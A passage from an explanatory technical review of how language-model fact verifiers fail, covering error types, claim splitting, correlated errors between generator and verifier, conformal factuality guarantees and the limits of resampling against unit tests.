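| Overlooked a detail | 47.1% | The document identifies a motor-racing manager as the son of Romulus Kolles. The claim calls him the "youngest son". | False accept |
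| Misread the evidence | 36.8% | A camera's click alerts a lion to a photographer. In the claim, it alerts the lion to "the hunter", which is the text's name for the lion itself. | False accept |
| Generalised too far | 8.8% | A council transcript records that a motion carried. In the claim, the council approved it "unanimously". | False accept |
| Made a numerical error | 7.3% | A verifier miscounts the patients in a vaccine trial. | False reject |

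In the vaccine trial, 5 of 14 vaccinated patients and all 6 placebo patients became infected. The difference in infection rates is 1 − 5/14 = 0.643, which matches the claim. GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated patients instead of 14, calculated a difference of 0.615 and rejected the claim.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Some apparent verifier errors are errors in the test's labels. Seo's group found 344 examples where at least one of four models disagreed with the human label and three automated judges found the model's reasoning sound. People re-examined them and concluded that the original label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the right answer was debatable in 159.

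After the group corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable examples, o1's score without worked examples in the prompt rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but its rank among nine verifiers fell from second to fifth. The method itself produced some of this improvement, because the group re-examined only examples where a model had disagreed with the label. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the sample and debatable ones 9.1%, but the sample had been filtered and balanced, so these rates do not apply to the original test sets.

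A verifier in use has to judge debatable cases too. In one, a spokesperson for the betting company Paddy Power said of an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant," and the claim was that the company had apologised. Verdicts on such cases depend heavily on the instructions. One of Seo's prompts let the verifier accept anything the document strongly implied. The other required the document to support every piece of information, and it included the nine worked examples. Among claims that were debatable because the document was incomplete or indirect, o1 accepted 87% with the first prompt and 60% with the second. An operator can therefore trade false accepts for false rejects by changing only the prompt.

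### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

Wang's group ran ElementCheck with different language models on 5,020 sentences from long answers. The evidence supported 82% of the sentences. For the other 18%, the evidence either contradicted the sentence or was inconclusive, and both count as unsupported here.

| Model running ElementCheck | False accepts (share of unsupported sentences) | False rejects (share of supported sentences) | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
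|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 13% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20% | 33% | 73.4% | 69.5% |

The two models have almost the same balanced accuracy but would make very different filters. GPT-4o-mini accepts more than twice as many unsupported sentences as GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.1 rejects a third of the supported ones. GPT-4o-mini's plain accuracy is 11 points higher, mainly because most sentences are supported and it accepts more of those. A system that accepted every sentence would reach about 82% plain accuracy, which is higher than either model.

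Both models also recognised only about a quarter of the contradicted sentences as contradicted. Labelling such a sentence inconclusive still keeps it from passing as supported, but a system that corrects contradicted claims and deletes inconclusive ones would then delete a sentence that it had the evidence to correct.

Newer models have improved on this slightly. Wang's group kept GPT-4o-mini for extracting statements and searching, and replaced only the model that gives the verdicts. Balanced accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.7% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and to 75.1% with Qwen3.6-27B. Changing this model can't recover evidence that the search missed, so some of the remaining errors probably come from earlier stages.

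### Does splitting text into smaller claims help?

Researchers disagree about whether to split claims into parts before checking them, as most of these systems do. The argument for splitting is that a verifier may accept a whole claim when the evidence strongly supports two of its parts but contradicts a third. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this failure with a medical claim that had the direction of a nerve-cell effect wrong. After splitting the claim, the system checked that part alone and reached the right verdict.

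The argument against splitting sentences into parts is that the verifier can make a mistake on each part. Many systems accept a sentence only if all its parts pass. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported parts, and these errors are independent, it wrongly rejects 19% of supported sentences with four parts (1 − 0.95⁴) and 40% of those with ten. False accepts should become rarer, because an unsupported sentence passes only if the verifier wrongly accepts every unsupported part.

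Wang's group observed this trade-off when they changed only how the system represented each sentence. The system falsely rejected 14% of supported sentences when it checked them whole, and 39% when it split them into triples of subject, relation and object. The balanced accuracies, 65% for whole sentences and 68% for triples, imply that false accepts fell from about 56% of unsupported sentences to 25% with triples. Triples also used 2.9 times as many tokens.

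Published results on whether splitting claims helps are mixed. *QuanTemp* reports that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6% on numerical claims. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the specialised verifier, found almost no change for GPT-4 at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verification of numerical claims worse, because some of the sub-questions led the model into side issues. Its system also generated several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered the aspects that splitting was meant to bring out.

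Differences in verifier quality explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested two verifiers on claims from Wikipedia, using FActScore's method to split each claim into about four parts. Splitting raised the balanced accuracy of the weaker verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered MiniCheck's from 80.0% to 71.1%. Simpler claims help a weak verifier, which struggles with complicated ones, but a strong verifier can already handle the whole claim, so splitting mostly gives it more chances to make errors.

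The quality of the splitting also matters. On longer answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% when VERISCORE split them into five claims per answer, and 57.9% when FActScore split them into nine. When Hu's group had a model review and repair FActScore's claims before verification, the score rose to 67.0%. Most of the loss therefore came from badly written claims, which a better prompt or splitter can fix.

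### Evidence for each part

Splitting a claim also creates a need for evidence on every part. Akhter's group tested this by having the model Qwen3-14B decide whether each of their Twitter rumours was true or false. Without splitting, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.564. With the smaller claims, a human verdict on each, and the sentences that annotators had selected as evidence for each, it reached 0.627. Repeating all of the rumour's evidence after every smaller claim gave 0.587, which was not a reliable improvement over no splitting.

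The gain depended on the human verdicts. With the selected evidence but no verdicts, the score was 0.549, slightly worse than without splitting. With its own verdicts, Qwen3-14B scored 0.596 on the selected evidence and only 0.434 on the repeated evidence. An automatic system has neither human verdicts nor human-selected evidence. Akhter's group also had neither for MMM-Fact, a set of claims from many fields, and there splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

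Qwen3-14B was itself poor at detecting false claims. It identified 31% of the false smaller claims, and only 28% of the claims it called false were false. These rates are imprecise because the test contained only about 21 false claims. The paper concludes that answering "unverified" does less damage than a wrong verdict, which is plausible, but it offers little evidence for this. A more cautious verifier that answered "unverified" for 35% of claims, compared with Qwen's 16%, led to a final score of 0.584 with the selected evidence, slightly below the 0.596 with Qwen's verdicts.

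### Fitting the claims to the verifier

There may be no claim size that suits every verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that different verifiers were most confident with claims of different sizes. One older model did best with two facts per claim instead of one. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether to keep splitting a claim, rewarding it when the verifier became more confident. Accuracy was on average 12 percentage points higher than with existing splitting methods.

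But a verifier can be confident because it has missed the problem. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried Lu's method on long answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It produced only 1.7 claims per answer, and the system accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere's splitter produced about 31 claims per answer. With it, the system accepted 61% of supported answers and rejected 50% of unsupported ones. Claim size does not explain the whole difference, because the two setups used different verifiers, and Lu's method received whole answers while Magomere's received single sentences.

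Neither result is good enough for a filter, since the balanced accuracies were 51% and 56% and guessing would give 50%. Magomere's group then replaced their verifier, MiniCheck, with ClearCheck, which Seo's group had trained on artificial multi-step examples. ClearCheck had scored higher than MiniCheck on single claims (83.8 against 81.2), but it did worse on the Bing Chat answers, at 52%, because it tended to reject answers with so many claims. A verifier's score on single claims is therefore a poor guide to its performance on whole answers.

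ElementCheck is meant to avoid the choice by splitting only complicated sentences. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the share of sentences that needed a second round of checking from 59% to 21%, with no loss of balanced accuracy. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VERISCORE and FaStFact all covered, ElementCheck was no better than VERISCORE at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8% against 74.4%), but it was better at telling contradicted sentences from inconclusive ones. Selective splitting seems to match the accuracy of splitting everything with less work, at least with this model.

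### Can a poor generator be a good verifier?

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* that FLAN-T5-11B, the least factual generator in their study, was the best verifier, outperforming GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. This can happen because a generator working from memory has to know the facts, while a verifier given evidence only has to compare the claim with that evidence.

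Later results support the distinction but not the ranking. In Seo's comparison, large general-purpose models scored highest, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 73.9 even with worked examples. MiniCheck, which is slightly smaller, scored 81.2, the same as the general-purpose Qwen2.5 32B scored without examples. A small model can therefore be a useful verifier, but it seems to need training for the task.

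## What happens when the verifier's errors meet the generator's?

A verifier that makes mistakes can still remove most of the false claims from an answer. How many remain depends on three rates: how often the generator is wrong, how often the verifier accepts a false claim, and how often it accepts a true one. The results are fairly reassuring for single claims but much less so for long answers. The calculation also assumes a fixed false accept rate, but a verifier that tends to make the same mistakes as the generator will accept more of its false claims.

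### A thousand claims, a hundred of them false

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are false. The verifier accepts 20% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| False claims | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All claims | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The reader sees 830 claims, of which 20 are false, so the residual error is 2.4%. Without the verifier, it would have been 10%. But more than half of the 170 flagged claims are true.

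For the general formula, let *e* be the generator's error rate, *a* the false accept rate and *t* the true accept rate. False claims that pass make up *ea* of everything written, and true claims that pass make up (1 − *e*)*t*, so

residual error = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*t*).

Dividing the false claims that pass by the true ones gives a simpler version:

false claims per true claim = *e*/(1 − *e*) × *a*/*t*.

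Before the check, there is one false claim for every nine true ones. The verifier accepts 20% of false claims and 90% of true ones, which multiplies that ratio by 0.2/0.9 and leaves one false claim for about every 40 true ones. For a given starting ratio, the residual error depends only on *a*/*t*, the ratio of these two acceptance rates, so a stricter verifier reduces the error only if it lowers *a*/*t*. A verifier that accepted 10% of false claims and 45% of true ones would leave the same 2.4% residual error and reject more than half of the true claims.

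Real verifiers can be much weaker than this. At the rates measured for ElementCheck, where 18% of sentences were unsupported, 10% of the sentences accepted by the GPT-4o-mini version would be unsupported, as would 6% of those accepted by the GPT-5.1 version. Still, any verifier that accepts a larger share of true claims than of false ones lowers the error rate among the claims it accepts.

Correction can undo this gain. Suppose the rewriting model repairs all 80 flagged false claims but introduces errors into a fifth of the 90 flagged true ones. That adds 18 false claims to the 20 the verifier missed, so 3.8% of the final claims are false.

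### From single claims to whole answers

Now take drafts of 20 claims, with all errors independent, and a strict rule that rejects a draft if the verifier flags anything. Each claim passes with probability 0.83, so the whole draft passes with probability 0.83²⁰, or 2.4%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the residual error.)

A claim that passes is true with probability 0.81/0.83, so an accepted draft is free of error with probability (0.81/0.83)²⁰, or 61%, up from 12% for an unchecked draft. But the verifier also rejects 88% of error-free drafts (1 − 0.9²⁰), because it has 20 chances to flag a true claim. The system would need about 41 drafts on average to get one accepted, compared with 8.2 if the verifier were perfect.

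Deleting only the rejected claims works better with the same verifier. A false claim remains only if the generator writes it and the verifier accepts it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per claim. The chance that a 20-claim answer ends up with no false claims is therefore 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Deletion thus gives slightly more error-free answers than the strict rule and needs one draft instead of 41, but it loses on average 1.8 of the 18 true claims. The strict rule makes sense mainly when an answer with gaps is useless.

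### What changes when the generator improves

A 10% error rate was realistic for ordinary use in 2025. OpenAI found that, in answers to real ChatGPT requests with web browsing on, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were false, compared with 9.6% for the main GPT-5 model and 4.5% for its reasoning version.

AIGazine cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking's figures of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers with a major error. These were measured differently from the 4.5% figure, so they don't show a drop from it. In the same comparison, GPT-5's reasoning version was at 1.1%.

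Models have continued to improve since then, but unevenly. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* results in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The accuracy of a model's claims can also improve more than the accuracy of its answers. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because they contained more claims.

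Error rates also depend heavily on the task. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five recent models for code and counted the software packages they named that do not exist. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in a 2024 study also had a rate of 3.6%. On *HalluHard* (2026), a set of deliberately difficult questions about law, research, medicine and code, the hallucination rate with web search was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

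The next table shows counts per 1,000 claims for generators with different error rates. All are checked by the same verifier, which accepts 20% of false claims and 90% of true ones.

| Generator's error rate | False claims stopped | False claims passed | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 60 | 70 | 77% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
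| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

When 1% of the generator's claims are false, the verifier rejects about 12 true claims for every false one it catches. Deleting every flagged claim is then worthwhile only if one false claim does more harm than 12 true ones do good. That may be the case for drug doses, but it probably isn't for a travel guide.

Correction can even make a good generator's output less accurate. If the rewriting model again repairs every false claim but spoils a fifth of the flagged true ones, it adds about 20 errors to the two the verifier missed, and the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.2%. To keep the error rate from rising, the rewriting model would have to spoil no more than 8% of the true claims it receives.

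For half of its flags to be right when 1% of claims are false, this verifier could reject only 0.8% of true claims instead of 10%. Some graders probably achieve this. OpenAI's grader flagged 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims in total, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.8% of the true ones. It may have flagged so few partly because it was lenient, in which case GPT-5.2's real error rate is higher than the measured one. OpenAI notes that the models detecting the errors may also make errors.

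### When both models believe the same thing

Some false claims are harder for the verifier to catch than others, although so far we have assumed that it has the same 20% chance of accepting any of them. For example, if the generator learned a falsehood from a widely copied web page, a verifier trained on much the same text may have learned it too.

Suppose that half of the 100 false claims are beliefs the two models share. The verifier accepts all 50 of these and 20% of the other 50, so its false accept rate is 60%. It now passes 60 false claims along with the 810 true ones, and residual error rises from 2.4% to 6.9%. For drafts of 20 claims under the strict rule, the share of accepted drafts that are free of error falls from 61% to 24%. The pass rate rises from 2.4% to 6.2%, which an operator might mistake for an improvement.

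At a false accept rate of 90%, the check doesn't improve accuracy, because the verifier accepts the same share of false claims as of true ones. Above 90%, the accepted claims are less accurate on average than the unchecked text.

The false accept rate in the formula is the rate for errors the generator actually makes, so the verifier needs to be tested on those errors. A test set made by altering true statements, or from another model's mistakes, might show a false accept rate of 20% for a verifier that accepts 60% of its own generator's errors.

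### How often do models share their mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

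The 60% is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, not a false accept rate, and it matches the figure in the example above only by chance. To convert it to a false accept rate, suppose a verifier answers each question from memory and accepts the generator's answer if the two agree. It falsely accepts an answer when it is also wrong and picks the same wrong option. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, its false accept rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With random wrong choices, the rate would be 17%.

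Using a model from another company reduces the overlap, but not by much. In the larger collection, after accounting for the models' accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim's group knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

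More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture, so better models may not make more independent verifiers. Some of this similarity may come from the tests, though. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Tempting wrong options would also lead models to the same errors without any shared training.

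Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

### Can a model check its own work?

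A generator that checks its own answers from memory seems most likely to repeat its mistakes. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look Before You Leap* that such a model is poorly equipped to correct errors it is confident in. They don't measure this directly, but their experiments include Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer without outside help.

Self-Refine raised the FActScore results of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by 0.8 to 3.6 points on biographies. On short factual questions from Natural Questions, it lowered all three models' scores for overlap with the correct answer by 2.2 to 4.3 points. On the question set TriviaQA, one model gained half a point and the others lost 7.6 and 8.7. These results reflect both checking and rewriting, so some of the losses may come from rewriting correct answers. Larger models may do better.

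Self-checking looks better when the model can read the evidence. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b wrote biographies from Wikipedia pages. Then gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, each scored the claims against the same pages. Filtering by gpt-oss-20b's own scores kept more of the true claims, and the filtered answers more often contained enough correct information. When the source was available, the verifier's reading ability probably mattered more than its independence, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

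### Different verifiers and outside sources

A verifier can differ from the generator in how it works as well as in who built it. In the same experiment, Chen's group tested a 184-million-parameter model that only classifies whether one text follows from another. It did about as well as gpt-oss-20b on how often any text survived and how often the answer was sufficient. The paper describes it as more than 100 times cheaper to run, although its own estimates imply a factor of about 29. A model this small can't have memorized much about the people in the biographies, so it has few memorized errors in common with the generator, though it can still misread the evidence.

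Some claims can be checked without a model. For example, a lookup in the package registry can settle whether a software package exists, and it doesn't rely on anything the generator learned. The lookup would fail only if the generator had made up the package name and someone had since registered it.

Checking claims against outside sources keeps the verifier from relying on memories it shares with the generator, but the two models can still share errors if they read the same page. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, try to reduce both kinds of dependence. Their system checks each claim in a news summary against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat judge the claims as a jury, while a model from a third company extracts the claims and makes the corrections.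 Xie and Ni report that the summaries were more factually consistent after correction.

Adding verifiers helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, so a second verifier that always makes the same errors as the first changes nothing. If two verifiers with the rates in the first example make independent errors, and a claim has to pass both, they accept 4% of false claims and 81% of true ones. Residual error falls from 2.4% with one verifier to 0.5% with two.

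Verifiers also differ in quality, so a simple average can let the bad ones worsen the result. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used 33 verifiers to pick the best of several answers, mainly to mathematics and reasoning problems. Weighting the verifiers by their accuracy beat a simple average by up to 11.2 percentage points when the weights came from fully labeled data. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Their system, Weaver, therefore estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. This estimate assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once the truth is known, which Kim's results give reason to doubt for language models.

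### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

All of these methods try to make the verifier better or more independent. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead limit the effect of errors from a verifier that may be neither accurate nor independent. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes claims with low scores and sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of answers, say 80%, will contain no false claims.

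The operator first needs people to label every claim in a set of the generator's answers. The verifier gives each claim a score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim, much as Manakul's method does.

For each answer, the operator then finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims. Suppose the wrong date for Ingrid Solvane's professorship appears in three of five further answers, and no other false claim in her biography appears more often. Her biography then needs a threshold above 3, which also removes every true claim that appears in three or fewer of the answers.

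Suppose the operator has labeled nine biographies and wants 80% of future ones to be free of error. The operator sorts the nine thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the eighth. The threshold needed for a tenth biography is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: below all nine, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above all nine. In eight of those places it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so the chance of removing every false claim is 80%.

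With *n* labeled answers and a permitted failure rate α, the method takes the threshold ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The chance that every remaining claim is true is then at least 1 − α. If no two answers need the same threshold, this chance is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), so the method is not much stricter than necessary.

This argument holds even if the verifier is inaccurate or its errors are correlated with the generator's. If the two models make many of the same errors, the verifier gives those false claims high scores in the labeled answers, which raises the threshold. A weak verifier then removes more text instead of letting more errors through. This makes conformal factuality the strongest reply to the objection that the two models' errors combine.

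When the verifier and the generator make the same mistakes, reaching a target accuracy can require removing every claim. Suppose 25% of answers contain a false claim that the verifier gives the highest possible score. Any threshold that removes those claims also removes all the others, so an operator who wants 80% of answers to be free of error gets only empty answers.

### What the guarantee costs

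Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. For biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by 15 percentage points, from about 78%, and deleted a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by about as much and deleted roughly 10% of the claims. One shortened biography, of the Romanian political activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, kept little more than his occupation, his origins in Bessarabia and the years of his birth and death.

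The share of claims removed rises steeply with the target. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that a 90% target on medical questions left only 24% of the claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's scores. They raised this to 39% by training a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible.

They also let the target vary between questions. The system chooses a target at which it expects to keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports that target to the reader. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target deleted almost the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported targets ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were free of unsupported claims. The reader therefore gets a useful answer with a warning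 about its reliability, but a clinic may not want to send a medical answer that has a 37% chance of containing an error.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on correct labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' judgments. Labeling by hand is slow, and Cherian's group needed thousands of examples, so they had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the medical claims with reference answers, many of which a language model had written. A guarantee based on such labels limits how often the filtered answer conflicts with the model's labels. If that model makes the same factual mistakes as the generator, their errors are again correlated, and the guarantee doesn't count the false claims that the model labeled as true.

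The guarantee is also an average over questions. For biographies with an 80% target, the method could be right 95% of the time for famous people and 50% for obscure ones. Cherian and colleagues found that accuracy varied in this way with how many people had viewed the person's Wikipedia page. Their version sets a separate threshold for each group, so it keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about rare ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also gives guarantees for each group, using scores from several language models, and notes that a valid guarantee does not determine how many claims are kept.

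With few labeled answers, the result depends on which ones the operator happens to use. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into halves, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the splits.

The method also assumes that one claim can be removed without affecting the others. The model that joins the remaining claims into a text must not add or change claims. In a chain of reasoning, deleting a step may leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to such cases.

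The hardest condition to meet in practice is that new questions and answers must resemble the labeled ones. Chen's group tested a case where they don't, setting the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and then applying it to answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics, so an operator who switches to a new generator needs new labels.

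In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. When they set the threshold using labeled answers with the same proportion of planted false claims, the share returned to the target. But far more answers were then empty, and an empty answer counts as error-free.

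## Can drawing more drafts make up for an imperfect verifier?

Drawing more drafts raises the chance that the verifier accepts one, but it doesn't raise the chance that an accepted draft is right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that resampling therefore can't raise accuracy above a certain limit, however many drafts are drawn. The more often the generator gets a question right, the higher the limit for that question. A stricter threshold or a better combination of verifiers can raise the limit, but only if at least some of the verifiers score right drafts differently from wrong ones.

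### Where the ceiling comes from

The generator writes each draft independently of the rejected ones, so for a given question, an accepted tenth draft is just as likely to be right as an accepted first draft. This likelihood is one minus the residual error, calculated for whole drafts instead of single claims.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let *s* be the chance that a draft passes and *c* the share of passing drafts that are right. If the system draws up to *N* drafts, then

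chance of returning a right answer = *c* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

As *N* grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the result approaches *c*. In the earlier example of 20-claim drafts under a strict rule, 61% of accepted drafts had no errors, so with that generator and verifier, drawing more drafts cannot raise the chance of getting an error-free draft above 61%.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. On an easy question, the generator gets 90% of drafts right. Out of 1,000 drafts, the verifier accepts 855 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 98.8% of accepted drafts are right. On a hard question, the generator gets 5% of drafts right. Out of 1,000 drafts, the verifier accepts about 48 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so a third of accepted drafts are right. If the generator never gets the answer right, perhaps because it has learned a wrong birth year, every accepted draft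 is wrong.

The next table shows this verifier's results on 500 easy and 500 hard questions. If no draft passes within the limit, the system gives no answer. The last two columns show scores, with one point added for each right answer and either one or four points subtracted for each wrong one.

| Most drafts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Value if an error costs 1 | Value if an error costs 4 |
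|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 451 | 53 | 496 | 398 | 239 |
| 2 | 529 | 94 | 377 | 435 | 153 |
| 5 | 584 | 185 | 231 | 399 | −156 |
| 10 | 625 | 267 | 108 | 358 | −443 |
| No limit | 661 | 339 | 0 | 322 | −695 |

With more drafts, the number of right answers keeps rising, but the number of wrong ones rises faster. After one draft per question, the system has answered most of the easy questions, and 86% of the questions left are hard. Further drafts therefore go mainly to hard questions, where two out of three accepted drafts are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit is two drafts per question. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is one, and allowing five is worse than answering nothing.

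If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, an accepted draft is worth returning only when its chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 80% when *k* is 4. On the hard questions, an accepted draft has a 33% chance of being right, which is below both thresholds.

### Tests on short programs

Stroebl's group tested the argument on code, where the usual verifier is a set of unit tests that run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The group used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks that come with unit tests. Other researchers had already written much more thorough tests for both. The group used the original tests as the verifier and the more thorough tests to decide whether a program was correct. They sampled 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from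 most models.

One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones.

The weaker the generator, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several models' accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling would have let those models match GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were right, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on those tasks.

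Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a right program and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong one. They allowed up to 200 attempts and subtracted nothing for computation. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

These limits depend on how sharply tasks divide into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers described HumanEval as 58% easy tasks, where 87% of programs were right, and 42% hard tasks, where 13% were right. The tests accepted every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so only about 37% of accepted programs on hard tasks were right. The best limit was therefore at most three attempts, even when the penalty for an error was smaller than the reward for a right answer. For the Code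 Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs grew more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limits were much higher when the penalty for errors was small. The researchers could not explain the difference.

The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the specific limits are weak evidence about current models. Many hard questions are easy for a stronger generator, which raises the average limit. The argument still applies to the questions that remain hard for it.

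### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

Later tests support the ceiling, but they also show that the false accept rate depends on the model. In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that the share of a model's wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted, because that rate is a share of accepted programs, while the false accept rate is a share of wrong programs.

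Suppose a weak model writes 100 right programs and 900 wrong ones, and 5% of the wrong ones pass the tests. A strong model writes 850 right programs and 150 wrong ones, but its mistakes are subtler, so 30% of the wrong ones pass. Each model gets 45 wrong programs past the tests. If the tests accept every right program, wrong programs make up 31% of the weak model's accepted programs and only 5% of the strong model's.

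An operator who switches to a better generator therefore can't keep using the old false accept rate. If the verifier gives scores, the operator can adjust its threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more of the wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, the pattern disappeared. Unit tests only pass or fail a program, so they have no threshold to reset.

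Problems outside programming also varied widely in difficulty in Iyengar's data. Llama-3-8B solved problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With thousands of attempts, 98% of the problems had at least one right answer, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

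With few drafts, false rejects can do more harm than false accepts. In one test, a software agent resolved 32.5% of 492 real programming issues with a single attempt at each. When a language model filtered out patches it rated as probably wrong, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the filter also rejected good patches and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

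### The first draft that passes, or the best of *N*

Resampling usually returns the first draft whose score passes a threshold, whereas best-of-*N* returns the highest-scoring of *N* drafts, even if that score is low. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how a verifier's errors affect each method.

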